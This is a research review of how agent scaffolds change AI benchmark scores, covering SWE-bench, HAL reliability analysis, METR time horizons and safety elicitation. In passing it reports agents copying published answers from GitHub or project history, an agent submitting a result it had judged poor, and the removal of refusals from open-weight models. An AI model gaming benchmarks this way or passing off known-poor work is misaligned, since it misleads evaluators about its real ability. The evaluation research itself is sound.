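Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice among leading models does. One of their main examples is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with the scaffold that Scale AI used to compare models and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding program. With Scale's scaffold, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. That 4.9-point range is about half the 9.5 points that Opus 4.5 gained from the change of scaffold.

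Zhang and colleagues took these figures from Morph, a company that sells coding tools. The lower figure comes from Scale's own leaderboard. The higher one is less reliable, because the software firm Quesma (2026) marks it as self-reported in a chart, and other testers got lower scores from the same model.

| Scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 | Who ran the test | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Scale AI | 45.9% |
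| Claude Code | Augment Code | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Augment Code | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | Center for AI Safety | 51.4% |
| Auggie | Augment Code | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Self-reported | 55.4% |

Augment Code sells Auggie, so it had an interest in a low score for Claude Code. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, had no competing product. Its page *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also gives Anthropic's own figure for the model, 51.6%.

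Terminus-2 reached 51.4% even though its only tool is a command line, so the gap is probably due more to a poor result under Scale's setup than to any special strength of Claude Code. Without the self-reported score, the range is about 6 points. Scale's figure also has a margin of error of plus or minus 3.6 points, according to Morph.

The 4.9-point range between models depends on which models were at the top of the leaderboard. By September 2026, stronger models had been added, and the top six scores spanned 15.6 points. But that figure mixes scaffolds, because Scale had tested the top three models with mini-swe-agent and the other three with its earlier scaffold.

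A limit on steps can matter as much as the choice of tools. Scale AI allowed its first agents 50 steps and $2 per task, and acknowledged that these limits held them back. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the tasks in those early results, and 36.3% in a second run on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard with 250 steps and unlimited spending. The second run also used the model's high reasoning setting, which may account for part of the gain. Morph points out that some entries on the current leaderboard still have the 50-step limit, so even a standardised leaderboard can include agents with very different budgets.

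### Gaps of 34 points and more

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which researchers at Princeton University run, has produced much larger gaps. One of its tests, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, has 50 tasks from an older software repair benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of them with the SWE-agent scaffold but only 34% with the HAL Generalist scaffold. The same switch lowered the score of GPT-5 at its medium setting from 46% to 12%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini by nearly 48 points. With 50 tasks, chance would typically move the difference between two such scores by about 9 points, so these gaps are too large to be luck.

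SWE-agent is built for repairing software, while HAL Generalist is built for many kinds of task. The gaps therefore show how badly a general scaffold can do at a specialised job. They are poor evidence that an expert could raise a model's score by 34 points by improving a scaffold that already works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also led GPT-5 by 22 points under both scaffolds, so changing the scaffold did not change the ranking of the two models.

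CAIS found a case in which the scaffold does change the models' order. Under Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 56.7% of SWE-bench Pro and GPT-5.4 solved 50.5%. In the developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%. OpenAI's models did better in Codex, OpenAI's coding program, than under Terminus-2, gaining between about 4 points (GPT-5.4) and 25 points (the older GPT-5). Within the GPT-5.4 family, the smaller versions gained most. The "nano" version rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, ahead of the larger "mini" version and within three points of the full model. Someone who tested only with Terminus-2 would have thought the small versions were much weaker at this work.

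### A controlled test with three scaffolds

Published scores come from different teams with different budgets, so Zhang and colleagues also ran their own comparison. They wrote three scaffolds, paired each with three models, and ran every combination twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold sent the model the whole history each time and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one summarised old steps, offered fewer tools and retried after temporary faults. The full one also had the model check its work and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

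| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues compared the two effects by their variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The variance of a model's scores across the three scaffolds averaged 18.5, while the variance of scores across the three models under the same scaffold averaged 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. Changing the scaffold typically moved a score about 4.3 points from the model's average, while models under the same scaffold typically differed from their average by about 1.5 points.

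In the run records, agents with the minimal scaffold often reached a plausible repair but then ran out of steps or lost track of what they had found. The full scaffold's checks caught repairs that fixed the target problem but broke something else. These differences may explain the gap in scores.

However, the study's design made a high ratio more likely. Zhang and colleagues chose models with almost the same score on a coding leaderboard, between 44.6 and 45.4, which kept the differences between models small. They also deliberately made the minimal scaffold crude. Without that scaffold, the ratio falls to about 3.3. Each of the three models came first under one of the scaffolds, but never by more than 2.5 points, which is too small a lead to rank them reliably on 100 tasks.

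### Measuring whether a ranking would hold

Comparing one pair of scaffolds can show that a ranking changed once, but not how often rankings would change if the test were repeated with other tasks and scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines that question using generalizability theory, a method from psychology and education. In a school exam, for example, the method estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from the pupils, the questions and the examiners.

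Hardy and colleagues applied it to 29,923 runs from HAL, covering nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model. Their statistical model treats each success or failure as depending on several things at once. In simplified notation:

- *M* is the variance from differences between models that persist under every scaffold.
- *S* is the variance from differences between scaffolds that persist for every model.
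- *F* is the variance from fit, where a particular scaffold suits one model better than another.
- *T*ₘ and *T*ₛ are the variances from tasks that suit particular models or particular scaffolds.
- *E* is everything left over.

If each model runs on *n* tasks under *s* scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking of models is

M / (M + F/s + Tₘ/n + E/(ns)).

A value of 1 means that the ranking would hold under new tasks and scaffolds. The term *S* is absent because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their order. The fit between a model and a scaffold affects the ranking, and only testing with more scaffolds can average out that effect.

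Somebody choosing a finished product has a different question, since the model will always run in the same scaffold. Good scaffolds and good fit are then part of what the buyer wants, and the reliability of the ranking of pairs is

(M + S + F) / (M + S + F + (Tₘ + Tₛ + E)/n).

As an invented example, suppose *M*, *S* and *F* all equal 1, *T*ₘ and *T*ₛ equal 2, and *E* equals 3. With 100 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.98 for pairs but only 0.65 for models. Infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability for models to just 0.67, while ten scaffolds with the same 100 tasks would raise it to 0.89.

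Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in the HAL data. Depending on the benchmark, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for pairs and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. The lowest figure was for Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, where lasting differences between models accounted for only about 15% of the variation in their measured standing. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise that test's reliability to only 0.153, and no benchmark would gain more than about 0.10 from extra tasks alone.

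These estimates are rough, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds and most models did not run under all of them. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran under both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similar the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would be under two different scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.151, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.577. For CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, it was 0.852, with a range of 0.631 to 0.947.

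The analysis found about even odds that scaffolds matter more than models for differences that persist across benchmarks. It estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds have more influence than models on which tasks an agent solves. Agents with different scaffolds can therefore get the same total score by solving different tasks. Hardy and colleagues also found that, on every benchmark, exact scores were much less reliable than rankings, which is a reason to be wary of rules that apply once a model's score passes a fixed threshold.

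### Tests in which the scaffold hardly mattered

Dan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result to Zhang and colleagues on a newer version of SWE-bench Pro. They first repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, mostly because a correct solution could fail. In the vuls task, for example, the original description left out the instruction to remove the ending ".app", so agents that followed the description gave the wrong name. They then ran three models with freely downloadable weights on the remaining 642 tasks, each under three scaffolds.

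| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the model explained 2.7%. Both shares are small because most of the variation came from task difficulty and chance in individual runs. They correspond to typical differences of about 1.3 points between scaffolds and nearly 4 points between models. The measure that gave Zhang and colleagues a ratio of 7.8 gives about 0.2 here.

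The scores were so close to 100% that a better scaffold could add little. Inkling, which had the most room to improve, was the only model with a large gap between scaffolds, at 7.5 points. Most of the difference between models also comes from Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored so similarly that their order reversed under Pi, and when only those two are compared, the scaffold mattered about as much as the model.

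The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because scaffolds also had small effects in other tests where scores were much lower. Morph describes an experiment in which a team at the research institute imec ran two models on 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks under Claude Code, Codex and Pi. One model solved 33, 31 and 28 tasks, and the other solved 32, 33 and 32. With so few tasks, chance could hide a real difference of several points. The second model needed twice as much computing under Claude Code as under Codex, so a scaffold can change how much computing a model needs while barely changing its score.

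*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) found the same in investment banking. Its 100 tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet, took bankers five hours on average. An automatic grader scored each result against a checklist of about 150 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 under three general-purpose scaffolds, and GPT-5.2 scored between 54.5 and 56.7. GPT-5.2 came first under all three. It averaged 16 minutes per task in the fastest scaffold and almost 30 in the slowest, where it also got its lowest score.

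### When a scaffold suits one model and not another

On scientific tasks, the choice of scaffold had large effects that cancelled out on average. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 98 tasks based on real research, such as deciding which of five explanations best fits a set of measurements on a catalyst. It tested four models in both the Claude Code and Codex scaffolds.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
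|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

The average score is 37.1 under Claude Code and 37.2 under Codex, so neither scaffold is better overall. Almost all of the scaffold's effect comes from the fit between model and scaffold, the term *F* in the formula for reliability. Fit can reverse even a large lead. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Gemini 3.5 Flash by 25 points under Claude Code but lost to it by almost 5 under Codex.

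None of the four models comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, which wrote the two scaffolds. A model may do badly in another company's scaffold because it was trained with a different tool format, but *SciWorkBench* does not test this. An AI model graded the answers, and the researchers could afford few repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The two best agents were GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with 57.4, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, with 57.3. Neither model ran in the other's scaffold, so these scores are a better comparison of the two products than of the two models.

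### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from which scaffolds they compare. The largest effects appear when a comparison includes a scaffold that is crude, meant for other work, or poorly suited to the model. The banking study and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared only mature, general-purpose scaffolds, and most scores changed by one or two points. A scaffold that loses files or stops too early can ruin a good model's work, but once those faults are fixed, further changes seem to raise scores less.

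Any claim that scaffolds matter more than models depends just as much on which models are compared. Scaffolds will always look important in a comparison of three models with equal scores, but their effect would look small next to the difference between a leading model and one from three years earlier. Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to leading models of similar ability, which is reasonable for choosing between current products but less useful for studying long-term progress.

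A scaffold can help only if it supplies what the agent lacks. In the banking study, many failures came from a lack of professional knowledge. For example, one agent added expected cost savings to a company's revenue. Scores rose significantly when bankers wrote more of their working knowledge into the instructions, but changing the scaffold had little effect.

Some scaffolds also do work that the test is meant to measure, which can hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from a faulty data service. The benchmark's scaffold fetched every page, removed duplicates and retried after errors by itself. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, and a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8. The grader could also give invented records as much credit as correct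 ones. When the models had to do the scaffold's work and the grader compared their records with the true ones, scores ranged from 0 to 0.97 out of 1.

If two testers take different precautions against cheating, part of the gap between their scores may come from models copying answers. The published solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks are online, and some copies of the projects contained them in the record of later changes. Morph cites a user who found that Claude Opus 4.6, running in mini-swe-agent, looked up the answer in 21 of 100 tasks. Dan and colleagues found that another leading model had copied solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. CAIS blocks GitHub and hides the record of changes, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes similar precautions.

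### Which scaffold a tester should use

CAIS runs every model in the same scaffold, which favours models that happen to suit it. The programmer Simon Willison thought a leaderboard that gives every model the same instructions was important for a fair comparison, but noted that it doesn't measure the quality of the different scaffolds. For their main results, Dan and colleagues instead ran most Anthropic and OpenAI models in those companies' own scaffolds, and reported each score as that of the whole system, model and scaffold together. This is more useful to a customer who will buy both.

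To rank the models themselves, Hardy and colleagues recommend running each one under several scaffolds and spreading the tasks over different benchmarks. They project that dividing the same number of tasks among nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their combined estimates also matched the order of models on four outside benchmarks better than a plain average of HAL scores did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their estimates averaged 0.79 and the plain average of HAL scores averaged 0.46, although three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

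## What later scaffolds add to an AI model already built

People who bought the first iPhone in 2007 could install apps on it a year later. If scaffolds do for AI models what apps did for phones, a model should keep getting more useful after its training ends, and forecasts that consider only the model will underestimate it. The most direct test is to run one model on the same tasks with scaffolds from different dates.

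### One model with many scaffolds

In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) collected scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, solved 33.6% of them with the SWE-agent scaffold and 53.6% with PatchPilot, which takes the model through set stages of finding, fixing and checking. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, from 2025, ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

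Both ranges need correcting. The 33.6% run dates from June 2024, and Anthropic released a better version of the model under the same name that October. The other scores start at 49.0% and come from the October version where the sources specify one, so part of the 20-point gain probably came from the newer model. The second range mixes two models. Opus 4 scored 67.6% with the minimal mini-swe-agent scaffold and 73.2% with a later version of SWE-agent. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-swe-agent, 77.6% with the richer OpenHands scaffold and 80.9% with Anthropic's own scaffold.

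*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger set of results, which the benchmark's maintainers publish for each leaderboard entry, and finds a wider range for the older model. Nine scaffolds running Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks (33.6% to 63.4%). One scaffold was entered three times with that model, on different dates, and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. This is the closest parallel to a phone that gains apps after its sale. But the leaderboard labels models inconsistently, and Liu and colleagues had to match the names by hand, so some of these entries may also have used the older version of the model.

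To see whether scaffolds add less to newer models, we can compare mini-swe-agent with each developer's own scaffold, using the survey's figures.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Developer's scaffold | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |
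| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 8% |

The gain in points shrinks, but a model that already solves three quarters of the tasks has fewer left to solve. For the Claude models, the share of failures that the developer's scaffold removes falls only slightly, and even that fall may come from the settings. Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning in the mini-swe-agent run. With medium reasoning it scored 74.4%, and using that score instead would raise the share to 25%. The developers' settings also differ from those of the other runs, so the table doesn't show whether scaffolds have become less useful.

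Scaffolds also have large effects on recent models' scores in other tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a command line, Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in the Meta-Harness scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's own command-line program and 80.2% in TongAgents. Both models scored much higher in another team's scaffold than in their developer's product, although teams that enter a leaderboard can tune their scaffolds to the test.

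In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, then tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing and reading files. The prediction failed. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between scaffolds, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6. Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so scaffolds that made a model write a plan may have replaced reasoning it would normally do by itself. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two.

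The largest recent gap between one model's scores with different scaffolds is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to work out. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports a score of 99.9%. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model got that score with OpenAI's own scaffold and scored 62.7% with a standard one.

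An old scaffold can hold back a new model by leading it to use poor methods. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined runs on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of the original code and 3% from images of charts. In CORE-Agent, an older research scaffold, the shares were 21% and 31%. Reading a chart worked 93% of the time when the code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code. The failed readings in the second case account for most of CORE-Agent's lower score.

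### How METR measures time horizon

Benchmark scores stop being informative once models solve nearly all the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a measure that can keep rising. A model's *time horizon* is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent using the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

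P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. A better scaffold would raise the chances and so push *h* up.

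GPT-5's time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 can do half of what an employee does in two hours, because METR's human testers start each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would, and the tasks have clear goals that a program can check.

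The exact figures are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly change their doubling time. Such errors matter less when METR compares two scaffolds, because both agents face the same tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) points out that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI agents than tasks that take 2 minutes, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This does affect comparisons, because a scaffold that doubles a weak model's horizon may have improved the model less than one that doubles a strong model's horizon.

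### METR's comparison of scaffolds

METR usually tests models in two simple scaffolds of its own. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals and pick one. Many people suspected that commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex would do much better, given how much work had gone into them.

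In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. To judge whether the differences could come from luck in the choice of tasks, METR recalculated the time horizons on many *bootstrap samples*, which are random redraws of the results in which some tasks appear more than once and others drop out. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, about what two equally good scaffolds would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but could plausibly be due to chance.

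METR also checked whether its token limits had held the products back. It had allowed Opus 4.5 8 million tokens per run (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and GPT-5 16 million. METR plotted the horizon each agent would have had at lower limits, counting unfinished runs as failures. The line for Claude Code was still rising near the limit, so METR repeated the test with a limit of 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed.

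The run records suggest why the products did no better. People normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check the agent's work, but METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, even though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified the result as poor and submitted it anyway. METR acknowledged that its adaptations of both products were rough and that better prompts could have helped moderately. It had also tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex better, though it doubted that switching models would more than double the horizon.

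The comparison found no difference between the scaffolds, but it could have missed one. The percentages show how often each scaffold won, not how large an advantage the comparison could have missed, and METR's remark about GPT-5-Codex suggests that it could have been substantial. The results do suggest that METR's figures were not far below what good products could achieve at the time. But because the scaffolds dated from about the same period as the models, the comparison can't show what scaffolds written two years later would add to Opus 4.5.

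### The case that hidden gains remain

Critics argue that METR's tests miss much of what agents can already do. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post from April 2026, argued that much of the improvement programmers noticed during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, so METR's chart had understated the abilities of the best available agents since May 2025. The post originally said that METR had never tested these products. It was corrected after a reader pointed to METR's comparison, though one author still found the result "really surprising".

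Their other criticism, that few of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were long, also bears on the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 already succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of between 16 minutes and about an hour, so a better scaffold's benefit could appear only on the few longer tasks. A METR researcher agreed that the suite could not accurately measure Opus 4.6, but said that long tasks are hard to design. METR now calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

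Programmers' experience and METR's result could both be right. A product that shows its plan, asks questions and lets a person correct it can save a programmer a lot of time without making the model better at working alone. But the products have also done better in autonomous tests. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found notable improvements when Anthropic and OpenAI models ran in their developers' scaffolds instead of mini-swe-agent. In the developers' scaffolds, the agents searched and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much. METR's result may differ because its simple scaffolds are better than mini-swe-agent, or because its tasks need less searching.

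According to Starace, METR treats the figures in its original paper as reasonable lower bounds because good *elicitation* can make a very large difference. Elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can in a test. For that paper, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others.

### Converting improvements into training compute

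Researchers were trying to measure such gains before time horizons existed. In 2023, they could improve a finished model by adding a scaffold, giving it tools, changing its instructions, choosing among several of its answers, or *fine-tuning* it (training it briefly on extra examples). Papers on these techniques used different tests, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared the methods by converting each improvement into the amount of extra computing during training that would have achieved the same result.

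Suppose a model trained with computing *C* scores 40% on a test, and a new tool raises its score to 55%. If a model without the tool would need training computing *C′* to score 55%, the tool's *compute-equivalent gain* is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the tool raises the score on that test as much as using five times the computing in training would.

One example is Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 times on many tests. A scaffold called LATS, in which a model explores several attempts and learns from its mistakes, gave a gain of more than 10 times on a programming test,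 but running it cost about 80 times as much. Most of the methods gave gains of more than 5 times, and the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training.

A gain on one test is weak evidence that a model will be more useful elsewhere. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic, for example, whereas more training improves almost everything it does. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and often could calculate only a minimum gain, so they had little confidence in individual figures. They also didn't know whether the gains would grow or shrink with larger models, or how much several methods would help when combined. Multiplying a tenfold gain from one method by a fivefold gain from another could therefore greatly exaggerate their combined value.

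### A forecast with two levels of elicitation

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published forecasts that explicitly allowed for better scaffolds, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple scaffold, which had three tools and a limit of 50 messages. The best public scaffold known to use that model reached 62.2%. They therefore made one forecast for basic elicitation, based only on their simple scaffold's results, and another for strong elicitation, which added the best published scores.

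Pimpale and colleagues made both forecasts in two steps. They first extended a straight line through the ratings that the best models had earned in users' blind comparisons of answers, then used an S-curve to convert the predicted rating into a score on each benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, which we can compare with the two forecasts for January 2026.

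| Benchmark | Basic elicitation | Strong elicitation | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.13 |

The strong forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, and the basic one was 27 points below the best score. But Pimpale and colleagues meant the basic forecast for a simple scaffold, so it should be compared with a score from one. In mini-swe-agent, a simple scaffold, Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the tasks, about 23 points more than they had predicted. They had expected the best scaffolds to add 33 points to the score from a basic one, but Anthropic's scaffold added only about 4 to Opus 4.5's score in mini-swe-agent. Their forecast of the best score was nearly right, but they overestimated how much of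 it would depend on an elaborate scaffold.

The two simple scaffolds aren't identical, and Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning in that run. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted because their method ignored a new kind of model, trained to reason at length before answering. Of the four sources of shortfall, improvement of the technology itself caused most of the error in the basic forecast.

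On Cybench, even the strong forecast was 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that few people had yet worked on scaffolds for this test, so past scores showed little about how much elicitation could add. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 1 around December 2026. Agents passed it a year earlier, although that result covers only five of the seven tasks. The earlier RE-Bench scores came from METR, which had not spent much effort on elicitation.

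According to Epoch AI, 421 people surveyed about the same benchmarks gave median forecasts for the end of 2025 of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench erred in the same directions as the researchers' forecasts. People who made no separate allowance for scaffolds therefore did about as well on those two tests as researchers who did.

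### When the next model learns what the scaffold did

A simple scaffold may have done so well in late 2025 because developers had trained the models to do what elaborate scaffolds used to make them do. Guo and colleagues call this "internalization". A developer has a model attempt many tasks in a setting where it can run code and see the results, then trains it to make successful behaviour more likely. A model that has learned to plan, test its work and recover from errors needs less help from a program that enforces those steps.

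Step-by-step reasoning is the best example of a scaffold's benefit later being built into the model. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues treated it as an addition to a finished model that users got by changing their instructions. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had trained models to reason this way by default. The improvement remained, but anyone comparing scaffolds on the newer models would no longer attribute it to a scaffold.

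Scores on SWE-bench Verified fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, solved 64.9% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code. That is more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved in any of the nine scaffolds in Liu and colleagues' data. But newer models also improve for other reasons, such as more training, and these scores can't separate those reasons from this one. A better test would add an old technique, such as a forced checking stage, to both an old and a new model. If training had absorbed the technique, adding it would help only the old model.

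Compute-equivalent gains give a rough idea of how long a scaffold's advantage might last. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about 21 months of growth, and a tenfold gain about 30 months. Better training methods would shorten these times, and copying the technique into the next model could remove the advantage much sooner.

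Forecasters need to know whether gains from scaffolds stay the same size or accumulate. Suppose three generations of a model score 40%, 50% and 60% in a minimal scaffold, and the best scaffold always adds 10 points. The best agents then score 50%, 60% and 70%. Someone who tests only with the minimal scaffold measures the trend correctly but underestimates each score by 10 points, and so is always one generation behind. If the gains instead accumulate outside the model, adding 10, 20 and then 30 points, the best agents score 50%, 70% and 90%, and the same tester misses half of the 40-point growth.

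The evidence so far is closer to the first case. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between minimal scaffolds and developers' scaffolds did not widen from one Claude model to the next. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.7 points for GPT-5 and 18.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, but two models from different companies are a weak basis for a trend. There is also little data on how far an old model could still improve, because few people write new scaffolds for old models when a newer one is usually a better starting point.

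Models and scaffolds also develop together. OpenAI updated Codex when it released GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the two changes together made computer tasks 1.9 times faster. A developer that trains a model for its own scaffold can make the pair work better without making the model work better with every scaffold. Some of the gain would then depend on using the two together.

Training can teach a model techniques more easily than it can give the model access to outside systems. A model can learn to search a database before answering, but it still needs permission to use the database and a program that connects the two. Other examples of access include software that tells GPT-4 the current time, which Eloundou and colleagues describe, and connections to a company's accounts or a laboratory's instruments. Better training doesn't remove the need for these connections. Coding benchmarks are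 a poor measure of their value because they give every agent the files it needs.

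## Safety tests of AI models that will later be given better tools

A customer choosing between AI models for coding needs to know how well each one works in today's products. Someone testing whether a model could help attack computer networks needs to know what it could do with the best tools anyone may build while it is in use, which is harder to determine. Of the four ways a test score can mislead, the most serious here is a score well below the model's best performance, because a developer that relies on it may release a dangerous model without enough protection.

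Testers have to look further ahead when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, than when it hosts the model on its own computers. The developer can retest a hosted model when better scaffolds appear, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary. It cannot recall published weights, and anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model, train away its refusals and connect it to tools that did not exist at its release.

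In one kind of safety test, the developer's staff try to get as much out of the model as the most capable people likely to misuse it could. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that this is difficult when the weights are public, because the staff would have to match what the entire machine learning research community could do. Redwood suggests forecasting how elicitation methods will improve and repeating the test as they do. But once a model has been published, a bad result can only serve as a warning.

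Models with public weights are also getting closer to the best closed ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, found that the gap had narrowed over two years. In the institute's 2026 cybersecurity tests, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

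### A score that rose from 0.05 to 1.00

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand of Project Zero, Google's security research team, showed how much a weak test can understate a model's abilities. They retested several models on CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Meta's researchers had concluded that no model did very well, but they had required each model to answer without writing out any reasoning.

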